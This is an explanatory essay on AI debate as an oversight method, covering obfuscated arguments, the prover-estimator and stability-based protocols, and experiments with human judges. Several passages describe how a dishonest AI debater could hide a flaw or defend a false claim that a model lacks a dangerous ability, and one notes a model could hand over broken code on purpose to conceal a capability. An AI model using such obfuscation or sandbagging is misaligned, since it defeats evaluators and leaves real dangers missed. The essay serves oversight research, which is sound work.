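In logic, "B implies G" is false only when B is true and G is false. If G is true, both assertions are true. If G is false, exactly one of them is false, and the opponent has to know whether B is true to tell which. The debater can defend each assertion the same way, with a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions. If G is false, exactly one of these is false, and an opponent who can't work out the truth of any of the chosen statements has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing which.

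An expert may know the right answer and still be unable to find the flaw in an argument for a wrong one. Barnes and Christiano explain that experts often know things through experience or through concepts that the judge lacks. Debaters have to argue in steps the judge can follow, and an expert's intuitions may not help them find an error among those steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the version of an argument a person can follow may be too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own version is short.

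An honest argument can look the same as an obfuscated one. It may also be long, and a single error could overturn it. The dishonest opponent can say, "There must be a mistake in there, but I don't know where," which is what an honest debater would say about an obfuscated argument. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly in the false one too.

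### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. RSA is a widely used encryption system, and anyone who could factor numbers of this size could break it.

Some fast tests prove that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. For example, if N is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2<sup>N−1</sup> by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, which proves that 91 is not prime but doesn't reveal that its factors are 7 and 13.

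An honest debater can use a primality test to show that RSA-2048 has smaller factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which.

The same trick works with any number of intervals. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater can divide the range from 2 to the square root into q intervals and claim of each one that it contains no factor. For RSA-2048, exactly one of these q subclaims is false. If q is 1,000 and the factor is equally likely to be in any interval, an honest debater who has to guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Unlike Bob in the debate about counting primes, the honest debater cannot tell which half of a range to dispute. A debater who could always tell could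 factor RSA-2048, because about a thousand correct choices in a row would identify the smaller factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking a proof about the fast test is much easier than factoring. If nobody can find a mistake in that proof, there probably isn't one, whereas nobody would expect to find the false interval even if it existed.

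The example also assumes that factoring is hard for the debaters. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly factored RSA-2048. The record is RSA-896, a 270-digit number that Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring with Claude on September 19. According to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?*, this took the equivalent of about 30 years of computing on one graphics chip. The site's operators estimate that RSA-2048 would take roughly 35 billion times as much work, and they attribute this year's records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents lowered the cost of attacking 1,024-bit keys, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

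It is harder to know what people have discovered privately. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details and did not say whether factoring was involved. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive systems to change their encryption quickly. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the agency's wording that the weakness affects common elliptic curves, which rest on a different mathematical problem, and that RSA might be fine for now. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, doubts that the wording can settle this. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery, told people to assume that it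 affects both elliptic curves and RSA (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). In November, there were rumours that one of the two companies had a fast factoring algorithm, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation.

If a debater could factor quickly, it could name the false interval and win. Whether an argument is obfuscated therefore depends on what the debaters can do, and two copies of a stronger model may find a flaw that two weak models could not. But a stronger dishonest debater can also build its arguments from harder problems.

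### A false "cannot"

Suppose Bob claims that no permitted method gets a model into a certain server. He sorts the methods into 1,000 families by the type of prompt, tool and training they use, and claims that every method in each family fails. But a method in one family works. Alice is sure that the model can get in, but she doesn't know which family to dispute.

Barnes and colleagues describe the same situation in abstract form. The debaters disagree about whether any string of 0s and 1s has a certain property. The honest debater has a good argument that such a string exists but cannot produce one. The dishonest debater divides the possible strings into cases and denies that any case contains one. If the honest debater has to keep picking cases at random, the dishonest debater almost always wins.

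If Alice picks one of Bob's 1,000 families at random, she has a 0.1% chance of being right. Even if she is right, Bob can divide that family into 1,000 smaller ones, which reduces her overall chance to one in a million. Spot checks barely help either. A judge who was initially 50% sure that the model had the ability would still be 49% sure after thoroughly testing 50 of the 1,000 families and finding nothing.

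Alice needs some reason to believe the model has the ability without knowing a method, just as the fast test shows a number is composite without giving a factor. For example, investigators may have traced a break-in to the model but lost the record of how the model did it. She could show the judge that evidence, and a judge free to weigh it might side with her. If her reason is only a hunch from seeing many similar models, she may be right but have no evidence to show. In both cases, she loses under the rule that she must name a specific route.

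If neither debater suspects that the model has the ability, Bob still wins, but his argument is not obfuscated in the strict sense because nobody knows that it contains a flaw. Better searching won't always solve this, since cryptography can hide a model's abilities from every efficient search.

### A false "can"

Suppose Alice claims that the model can make a known biological threat without human help, and presents a 20-step plan. Both debaters know the plan won't work, perhaps because the model keeps failing at much simpler laboratory tasks. Exactly one step would fail, but neither debater knows which.

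If Bob has to name the faulty step, he must guess among the plan's 20 steps, so Alice wins 95% of the time. Ten guesses would raise Bob's chance of winning to 50%, but the judge would then have to check half the plan.

The judge could instead estimate how likely the whole plan is to work. With one fault hidden among 20 steps, each step taken separately has a 95% chance of being sound. A judge who treats the steps as independent will multiply these chances together:

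0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36

The true figure is zero, because one of the steps is certain to fail. The judge gets 36% because he treats the steps as independent, when in fact the last must be faulty if the first 19 are sound. A judge who picks the likelier side would rule for Bob at 36%, but if the rules required the fault to be named, Alice would usually win. A developer who treats a model as dangerous above a 2% probability would still add safeguards at 36%.

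This way of judging also gives low scores to plans that would work. If all 20 steps were sound but the judge was only 95% sure of each, the plan would get the same 36%. The judge would have to be about 99.5% sure of each step to be 90% sure of the whole plan. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their physics debates, where the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about one small claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

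A single laboratory step may take weeks to test or be too dangerous to try, so a judge may be unable to check twenty of them. If each step were a line of code, the judge could check them all and would not need a debate.

A debater can also hide an exaggerated number by spreading the error across many parts. Barnes and colleagues consider a dishonest debater who overstates a total that both sides can only estimate over large ranges. If the total is 16 too high, the debater can add about 8 to each half, then 4 to each quarter, and so on. After four rounds the excess in the disputed part is only about 1, and after several more that part probably contains no error for the opponent to find. Alice could similarly exaggerate a success rate by adding a little to her figure for each of many groups of tasks.

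### Why "cannot" is the more natural form

Bob needs very little skill to defend a false "cannot". An inability claim covers every method in the budget, so the obvious defense is to divide the methods into groups and deny each one. An honest Bob would do the same, so the judge can't treat this kind of argument as a sign of dishonesty. To defend a false "can", Alice has to write a plan that looks right at every step but fails somewhere that a capable opponent can't identify. If the plan is for a cyberattack, the judge can usually have someone test it on a private copy of the target.

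A false argument that the model can do something dangerous is more of a problem in biology, where nobody may be able to test the plan by running it, but the result is a false alarm. False arguments that the model cannot do it are easier to produce and usually do more harm, because they lead evaluators to miss a real danger.

### Whether such arguments are rare

The evidence that obfuscated arguments are common is limited. It comes mainly from one team's work on a small set of physics puzzles, and the team did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Obvious cases like the factoring example may be easy to recognise and ban. Failed methods also often give clues in elicitation. If a model gets halfway into a server, Alice can see which family of methods to pursue, so her search is much easier than looking for a factor, where a near miss doesn't help.

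An honest debater could also argue that the opponent's whole argument is of a suspicious kind. Barnes and Christiano considered this the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion would be hard to explain to a judge. A physicist, for example, may sense that an approach to a problem will get messy but be unable to justify that feeling step by step.

If an obfuscated argument wins even occasionally, training will make the debater more likely to use one again, so the rarity of such arguments in ordinary discussion is not very reassuring. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) notes that they emerged naturally in the OpenAI experiments, and calls obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings". The paper gives the example of an AI system writing code that fails in a way that neither it nor the AI system reviewing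 the code can readily identify.

Experts can also miss flaws for a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses their researchers found are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. An argument that the systems were sound would have survived many capable opponents, although these were not cases of obfuscated arguments, since people did not know there was anything to find.

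The objection is more convincing for false "can" claims, which someone has to construct, than for false "cannot" claims, which have the dangerous structure from the start. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust a long argument only if it is still short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. The claim that every method fails usually meets neither condition, so newer debate protocols penalize the debater who makes it for its fragility.

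## Debate protocols built against such arguments

Since 2023, researchers have designed three debate protocols meant to stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. In all three, one debater, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer, and the other, the challenger, tries to show that the answer is wrong. In a debate about a model, Alice is the prover if the claim is that the model can do something, and Bob is the prover if the claim is that it can't.

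Researchers want a protocol to be complete, meaning that a prover with a correct answer can win whatever the challenger does, and sound, meaning that a challenger can defeat an incorrect answer whatever the prover does. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can find a flaw, the protocol is not sound, because obfuscated arguments can win. If the judge instead rejects every long argument, the protocol is not complete, because many honest provers have no shorter argument. The three protocols are sound under certain conditions, but each makes some honest provers lose.

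### Writing out the whole argument

A prover can hide a flaw by making large claims and breaking down only the ones the challenger disputes. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover write out every step in advance. The challenger then names one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest challenger can find the wrong step by redoing the whole argument and comparing the results, which takes about as long as writing it did. The honest side therefore wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

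A second version of the protocol allows for people disagreeing about a step. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The prover searches for studies, discards the badly run ones and combines the rest. Each time it discards a study, it predicts the chance that a person would agree the study has a clear flaw, say 75%. If the challenger objects, human raters look at that study, and the prover wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins at least 60% of such debates, and taking the majority verdict of about 65 debates would raise that to roughly 95%. The guarantee is useful only if small changes in the raters' opinions cannot change the final answer much.

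Conference slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a debate about a claimed ability. One debater says it can reverse the "one-way" function that Bitcoin relies on, which means working out an input from the output. The other supplies a list of inputs and replies that any such program will either take more than an hour or fail on at least one of them. The first debater hands over its code, the judge runs it, and it doesn't work. The judge doesn't need to understand the technical dispute. However, if the first debater had wanted to hide the ability, it could have handed over broken code on purpose.

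An honest Bob has much more to write. If the budget allows a million ways of setting up an attack, he has to show that each one fails, and Alice may have to repeat all of his tests to find a false entry. The judge still checks only one entry, so the protocol saves the judge's time but not the debaters'. A person must also be able, in principle, to check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful AI systems may do computations that cannot be written out in this way at any feasible length.

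### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* uses the same method to work out how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a circuit of about a million logic gates computes the answer to a question, and each gate combines two bits (0s or 1s) into one. The prover writes down every gate's output, and the challenger names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge needs to read about 20 bits to identify the gate and three more to compare its output with its two inputs. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit to the judge's reading.

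The paper defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. Its main theorem is that this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length for exactly those problems that debate can settle efficiently. These are the problems in PSPACE if the judge also gets some fixed advice for each length of question. The judge can't do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the question. Even a judge who chooses at random what to read must then inspect at least log<sub>2</sub>(n) − 3 bits of an n-bit question to be right two-thirds of the time.

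These results assume that the debaters can compute anything, so a challenger can always find the wrong gate and obfuscated arguments never arise. The paper lists debaters with realistic limits as an open problem, along with judges whose reasoning is opaque and questions that require human judgment. The number of bits is also a poor measure of the work needed to check a claim about a model. A judge can check a logic gate instantly, but testing the disputed step in a laboratory plan may take a month, even if the step takes only one bit to record.

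### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

A challenger who has to find the flaw needs to search the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a protocol in which the challenger doesn't have to find it. The challenger, now called the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover has to show that these probabilities are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

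1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for the wrong one. A larger gap is worth more points.
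5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process with higher stakes.
6. At the end, a person judges one small claim, and the prover gains or loses points according to how far the estimator's last probability was from that verdict.

Suppose Bob, the prover, falsely claims that 1,000 families of methods all fail. Alice, the estimator, is sure that one works but doesn't know which. She says his overall claim is almost certainly false, and gives each family a 0.1% chance of containing the method that works. Bob can score only by picking a family for which her figure is badly wrong. He doesn't know which family works either, so he will almost certainly pick one that fails, where her figure is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. Under the older rules, Alice would nearly always have lost.

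In practice, Bob would have to present the 1,000 families in small groups, because the estimator has to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations. In the proof, the bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims but only 64 for two. Ten rounds of splitting the families in half would be enough to reach a single family.

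An honest prover needs protection from a dishonest estimator too. This is the purpose of stability, written ρ. Suppose an estimator gives each true subclaim a slightly wrong probability, with no error larger than ε. The argument is ρ-stable if these errors can make the conclusion wrong with a probability of at most ρε:

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means that the argument is robust. For example, suppose a true claim has ρ = 4, but the estimator gives it a probability of only 10%, which is 90 points too low. To keep the subclaims consistent with that figure, the estimator must be wrong about at least one of them by at least 22.5 points. The prover picks that subclaim and the stakes rise fourfold, so an error a quarter of the size is penalized just as much. The estimator therefore gains nothing by spreading the lie over more rounds, and a person's verdict at the end exposes any remaining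 error. If ρ were 1,000, the estimator could hide the same lie behind errors of less than a tenth of a point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover who breaks a claim down *d* times earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average, provided that its argument is stable and it knows the answer to every subclaim. A prover who always lies can be limited to earning almost nothing. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the honest prover's guaranteed minimum is 1/256 of a point per debate, so training would need many debates to distinguish honest provers from lying ones.

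The soundness guarantee doesn't require a stable argument. If the only arguments for a true claim are fragile, the prover loses, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. For dangerous abilities, whether this is safe depends on the claim. Rejecting a true claim that a model cannot make a weapon leads to extra precautions, but rejecting a true claim that it can make one may lead the developer to release it without them, unless the draw rule prevents this.

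Chen, Li and Xun, who co-wrote the July 2026 version of the paper, found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The earlier definition of stability limited changes in conditional probabilities, which are the chances that one subclaim is true given what is known about others. The corrected definition limits changes in the probability of each subclaim on its own. In the 20-step plan with one hidden fault, each step on its own has a 95% chance of being sound, but if the first 19 are sound, the last cannot be. The corrected definition has to allow for errors like this, which are small in every subclaim but together always make the conclusion false.

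Two other limits matter for claims about a model's abilities. First, the soundness guarantee is an average over many questions, so a lying prover may still win some debates, while a developer deciding whether to release a model cares about one verdict. Second, the proof shows that a good estimator of manageable size exists, but not how to train one. The procedure used to construct it in the proof is one nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a language model with about a billion parameters to play both roles, and the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning.

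### Rejecting fragile arguments

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that gives a guarantee for each question. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. The challenger then calculates ρ, a measure of how fragile the argument is. If ρ is above a limit agreed in advance, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the calculation, and the prover has to defend it in the same way. After *d* rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the prover wins if its answer was right.

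The main example is a claim that most published studies support some conclusion. Suppose there are 300 studies and the prover says that 200 of them are sound and support it. If there is no majority, at most 150 do, so the prover must be wrong about at least 50 of the 200. A challenger who picks one of the 200 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding an error, and ρ is 4.

If the prover instead says that 50 out of 99 studies support the conclusion, a single error would overturn the majority. The challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so ρ is 50. If the limit on ρ were 10, the prover would lose without anybody checking a study, even if all 50 were sound. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable when people have to judge each piece of evidence, because human judgments are too imprecise to support such a narrow margin.

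The general calculation gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition is ρ. In the example with 300 studies, each of the 200 favourable studies gets a weight of 1/50, so any 50 of them weigh 1 and all 200 weigh 4. If the challenger picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, the chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion is false. The challenger needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which of them are false.

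One run of the debate therefore exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. If every claim breaks into 300 subclaims with ρ = 4, and the debate goes down three levels (d = 3), the probability is at least 1/64. After 191 runs, the chance of having exposed the false answer is at least 95%. That requires 191 human judgments, while checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would require 27 million.

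Each debater's incentive to be honest is also simpler to explain in this protocol than in prover-estimator debate. An honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, and a challenger who follows the rules has the same chance of catching a lie whatever the prover's strategy. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, which may make training less stable.

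Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If every step of an argument with d levels has a stability of at least ρ, limiting the chance of a wrong verdict to δ takes at least (1 − 2δ)ρ<sup>d</sup> answers to the questions at the bottom of the tree. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, that is 58 answers. The bound holds even if the judge can see the whole tree and has an honest challenger's help, and the count includes any answers the challenger looks up.

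However, the proof models human judgment as a black box, so the challenger can learn an answer only by asking for it. If failed attacks give clues about where to look next, a challenger may find a false subclaim after far fewer checks than the bound requires.

### How stable "can" and "cannot" are

Neither of the two papers on stability calculates ρ for claims about a model's abilities, but their definition applies directly to such claims, and the figures in this table are calculated from it. Each subclaim states whether one attempt or method succeeds. The last column gives the number of random checks needed to catch a false claim with 95% probability.

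| Claim | What the prover says about the attempts | ρ | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | A particular attempt succeeded | 1 | 1 |
| At least 30% of attempts succeed | 60% succeed | 2 | 5 |
| Fewer than 1% of attempts succeed | None succeed | 100 | 299 |
| Fewer than 1% of attempts succeed | 0.5% succeed | 199 | 595 |
| All 1,000 methods fail | All 1,000 fail | 1,000 | 950 |

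If Alice names one successful attempt, her whole claim depends on it, so the challenger knows exactly what to check. Naming five doesn't make her argument more fragile, because her claim is false only if all five are false. Confirming any one of them is still enough to establish it.

Bob's claim that all *q* methods fail has ρ = *q*, because any one success would overturn it. In the last row, a judge who never checks the same method twice still needs to test 950 of the 1,000. Arranging the methods in groups doesn't help. If Bob divides them into ten groups, each containing ten smaller groups of ten methods, each of the three steps has ρ = 10, so ρ<sup>d</sup> is still 1,000.

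Bob can make his argument more stable by claiming less. Suppose he says that fewer than a fraction τ of attempts succeed, and that every attempt on his list fails. With a million attempts and τ = 1%, he would have to be wrong about at least 10,000 of them for the first claim to be false. Each attempt therefore gets a weight of 1/10,000, and the weights add up to 100. In general, ρ is about 1/τ, and catching a false claim with 95% probability takes about 3/τ checks.

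This is the same number of attempts that an evaluator would need without any debate, by the rule that *n* straight failures leave a possible success rate of up to 3/*n*. Bob's list doesn't help the judge, who could have picked the same attempts at random. The number rises if Bob admits to some successes. If he says that a fraction *s* of the attempts succeed, then

ρ = (1 − s)/(τ − s)

When the admitted rate is 0.9% and the threshold is 1%, ρ is 991. An inability claim is therefore easiest to defend when the model is far below the threshold.

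A second debater adds little in such cases. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols with a single prover whom the judge doesn't trust. They work when the conclusion would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers were wrong, and one version needs a number of spot checks roughly proportional to 1/ε. For a claim about a success rate, with no admitted successes, ε is close to τ, so the number of checks is again about the same as in direct testing. Chen and colleagues see it as an advantage that the judge doesn't have to assume that two AI systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They also cite a proof that no such protocol can work for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

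Debate can save work when an argument has more structure than a list of trials. Suppose Bob says that every way of doing the task requires five skills, and that the model lacks all five. If the model can in fact do the task, then for each skill, Bob must be wrong either that the task requires it or that the model lacks it. The challenger can therefore pick any one of the five, and the judge only has to settle those two questions about it instead of testing 950 methods.

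Those two questions may be very hard to answer. "Every method needs this skill" is still a claim about every method, and if the judge can settle it only by going through a list of methods, ρ is again the length of the list. The saving is real only if the judge has another way to decide, such as a good explanation of why the skill is necessary. Alice might refute that explanation with a single example, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument did when they found severe harm that required no stealth. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob would also lose if he was wrong about the skill the challenger picked, even if the other four were enough to prove his conclusion. So he should list only skills he is sure about.

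### Claims with proofs of both "yes" and "no"

The theorem for prover-estimator debate covers only questions whose right answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone could check in a limited time. The proof can include human judgments and may be far too long for one person to read. The debaters break it into parts until they reach something a person can judge. Li and colleagues' completeness guarantee similarly requires an honest prover to have a tree of subclaims that ends in questions a person can answer.

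A working attack proves that a model can break into a certain server. Proving that it can't may or may not be possible, depending on how the budget defines the permitted methods. If the budget lists a million setups, a record of every one failing is a proof, though a long and fragile one. If the budget permits anything that a skilled team could do in a month, nobody can list every setup. Bob may be right that everything the team could try would fail, but he has no complete argument to break into subclaims.

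An honest Bob can therefore lose under these rules because no proof of his claim exists. His defeat is not evidence that the model can do the task, and if Alice has no working method, she can't prove her claim either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that developers can at least detect this problem in training, because the prover's average payoff will fall below a level they can calculate in advance. The developer would then know not to rely on the verdicts but would still have to decide what to do about the model.

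Even when a proof exists, the debaters may not know it. A list of a number's prime factors would prove whether it has a factor in a given range, but nobody has found the prime factors of RSA-2048. This is why the completeness guarantee also requires the prover to know the answer to every subclaim. Bob rarely knows the answers to subclaims about methods that nobody has tried.

A debater can narrow his claim until he can prove it, for example by fixing the list of methods or by claiming only a low success rate on a defined set of attempts. The judge then learns nothing about methods outside the list. Some parts of an argument are fragile because every step has to be right, as in mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could instead write those parts in Lean and debate only the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

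A mathematical proof can cover every method without listing each one, as with the random 128-bit key that no prompt can extract. Few claims about dangerous abilities can be proved this way. Whether a model can design a working virus depends on biology and on untried training methods, and nobody knows how to state the question in a form the proof checker Lean could verify.

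## Experiments with human judges

All three protocols end with a person judging one small claim, and their guarantees depend on that person usually being right. Since 2022, researchers have tested how well people judge debates, using questions about stories, scientific facts and detective puzzles.

### Questions about short stories

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a science fiction story of about 5,000 words and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. Workers saw the story alone, the story with short passages that hired writers had picked as evidence for each answer, or the story with both the passages and the writers' arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with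 the story and the passages. Adding the arguments brought no clear improvement, and a quarter of the workers surveyed afterwards said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers in that experiment had not replied to each other, so the team added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges, the better half of a pool of 32, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered correctly 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and passages, and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance.

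Those judges could look for the answer in the story themselves. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, twelve of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. One round could reveal about 2% of the story. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. A judge who continued *t* times and finally gave the right answer a probability *p* scored

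log<sub>2</sub>(p) − 0.05t

A judge who raised the probability they assigned to the right answer from 80% to 90% gained 0.17 points, which was more than the points deducted for three more rounds.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33% the judge had ended the debate too soon. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. The comparison between debate and consultancy is a little uneven because the team added consultancy several months after it began collecting debates, and six of the participants were members of the research team.

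Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported that debates between AI models helped judges answer the same kind of question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their decisions well. These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. People who can read the stories score about 89% on questions from the same collection, so the debates gave judges most of the accuracy they would have gained from reading.

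The later experiments probably succeeded because the story was hidden from the judge, so each genuine quotation gave the judge reliable information that was otherwise unavailable. It is less clear how much the arguments helped, since quoted passages had helped Parrish and colleagues' workers without any arguments, and Michael and colleagues did not test quotations alone. A judge assessing a dangerous ability might likewise learn as much from seeing the most informative test results as from hearing Alice and Bob argue about them.

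### Judges who already have an opinion

Many people have firm views about AI, which they rarely have about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, another subject on which people disagree strongly. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether specific claims about it were true. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o, supplied with relevant sources, argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them.

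Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Judges tended to adopt the consultant's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When they started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% switched. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% were still right at the end.

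Debate mainly protected judges from being talked out of correct answers. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was only 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Debate also did little to help judges who were confidently wrong. It corrected 33% of their mistaken answers, compared with 42% for consultancy, though this difference could also be due to chance.

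Judges were overconfident under both methods, but less so after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Judges would have scored 0.25 by always claiming 50% confidence, which is better than they did after consultancies.

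However, a consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. In open consultancy, the AI system argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used this harder comparison with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, and it was right on three out of four questions.

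In the researchers' first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after questioning the model. Half first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, but the difference was not statistically clear. Neither group beat the model, which was right 75% of the time. But when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, people who had read both arguments were more likely than the others to get the right answer. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

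The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first read GPT-4's answer, and half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help. Those who received it were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Ten others who worked without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

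Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. The fairer comparison for a claim about a model's abilities depends on who is advising the judge. A careful developer's safety case, written in good faith, is like open consultancy, and experiments have not yet shown that debate improves on it. If the developer or the model may be hiding something, a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is the better comparison.

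They also describe "implicit consultancy", in which a judge's expectations of what the model will say sway them before anyone has argued. For example, a judge may be ready to believe Alice because they have watched AI models succeed at many hard tasks, or Bob because their employer wants to release the model.

### An experiment with 507 judges

The largest of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), recruited 507 people and had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten inventions and discoveries, such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. The debaters knew more about the subjects than the judges did, but had no hidden text to quote.

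Each judge first gave an opinion on the general topic, such as whether people have ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges in each condition started with the right general belief. All the judges then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only researched them and gave up. After reading three rounds of arguments, they chose again.

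| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 judges) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question (89 judges) | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy (80 judges) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote (72 groups of three) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence (the same judges) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains for ordinary debate and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant, but the gain on related questions was not. In the debates, 19 judges switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. In the consultancies, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

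Debate clearly corrected some mistakes, but it did not make the judges reliable. With 92 judges, their final accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 68%, so they may have ended up no better than chance. They had started below 50% because many believed the false statements, which the researchers had written to sound plausible. Among judges who began with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which is still less than half.

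The researchers did not collect separate data on voting. They formed groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate. If three judges make independent mistakes and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

p<sup>3</sup> + 3p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p)

If each judge is right 57.6% of the time, the formula gives a group accuracy of about 61%, close to the observed 62.5%. By the same formula, a group does worse than its members when they are right less than half the time, so a panel's starting beliefs matter a lot. After the debate, the majority vote was right in 83% of the groups in which most members had started with the right general belief, and in 42% of the others. If a developer chose only biologists who doubted that any language model could do useful laboratory work, adding more of them to the panel would help little.

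In another condition, judges read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Collecting independent votes from several judges is therefore probably better than having them discuss the debate.

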